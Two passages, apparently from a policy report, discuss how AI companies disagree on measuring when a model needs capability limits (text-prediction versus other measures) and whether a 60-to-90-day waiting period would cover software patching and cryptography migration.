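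The companies also disagree about how to decide when a model is strong enough to need a limit. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed in November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error that can improve a model's abilities without improving its predictions of text.

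Even if everyone complied, a wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for only some hazards. PHP's developers needed 71 days to write their fix, and organisations then take a median of 43 days to install a patch. The wait would cover either step but not usually both. It would make almost no difference to a migration that takes years, such as replacing internet cryptography, unless governments and companies had already started.
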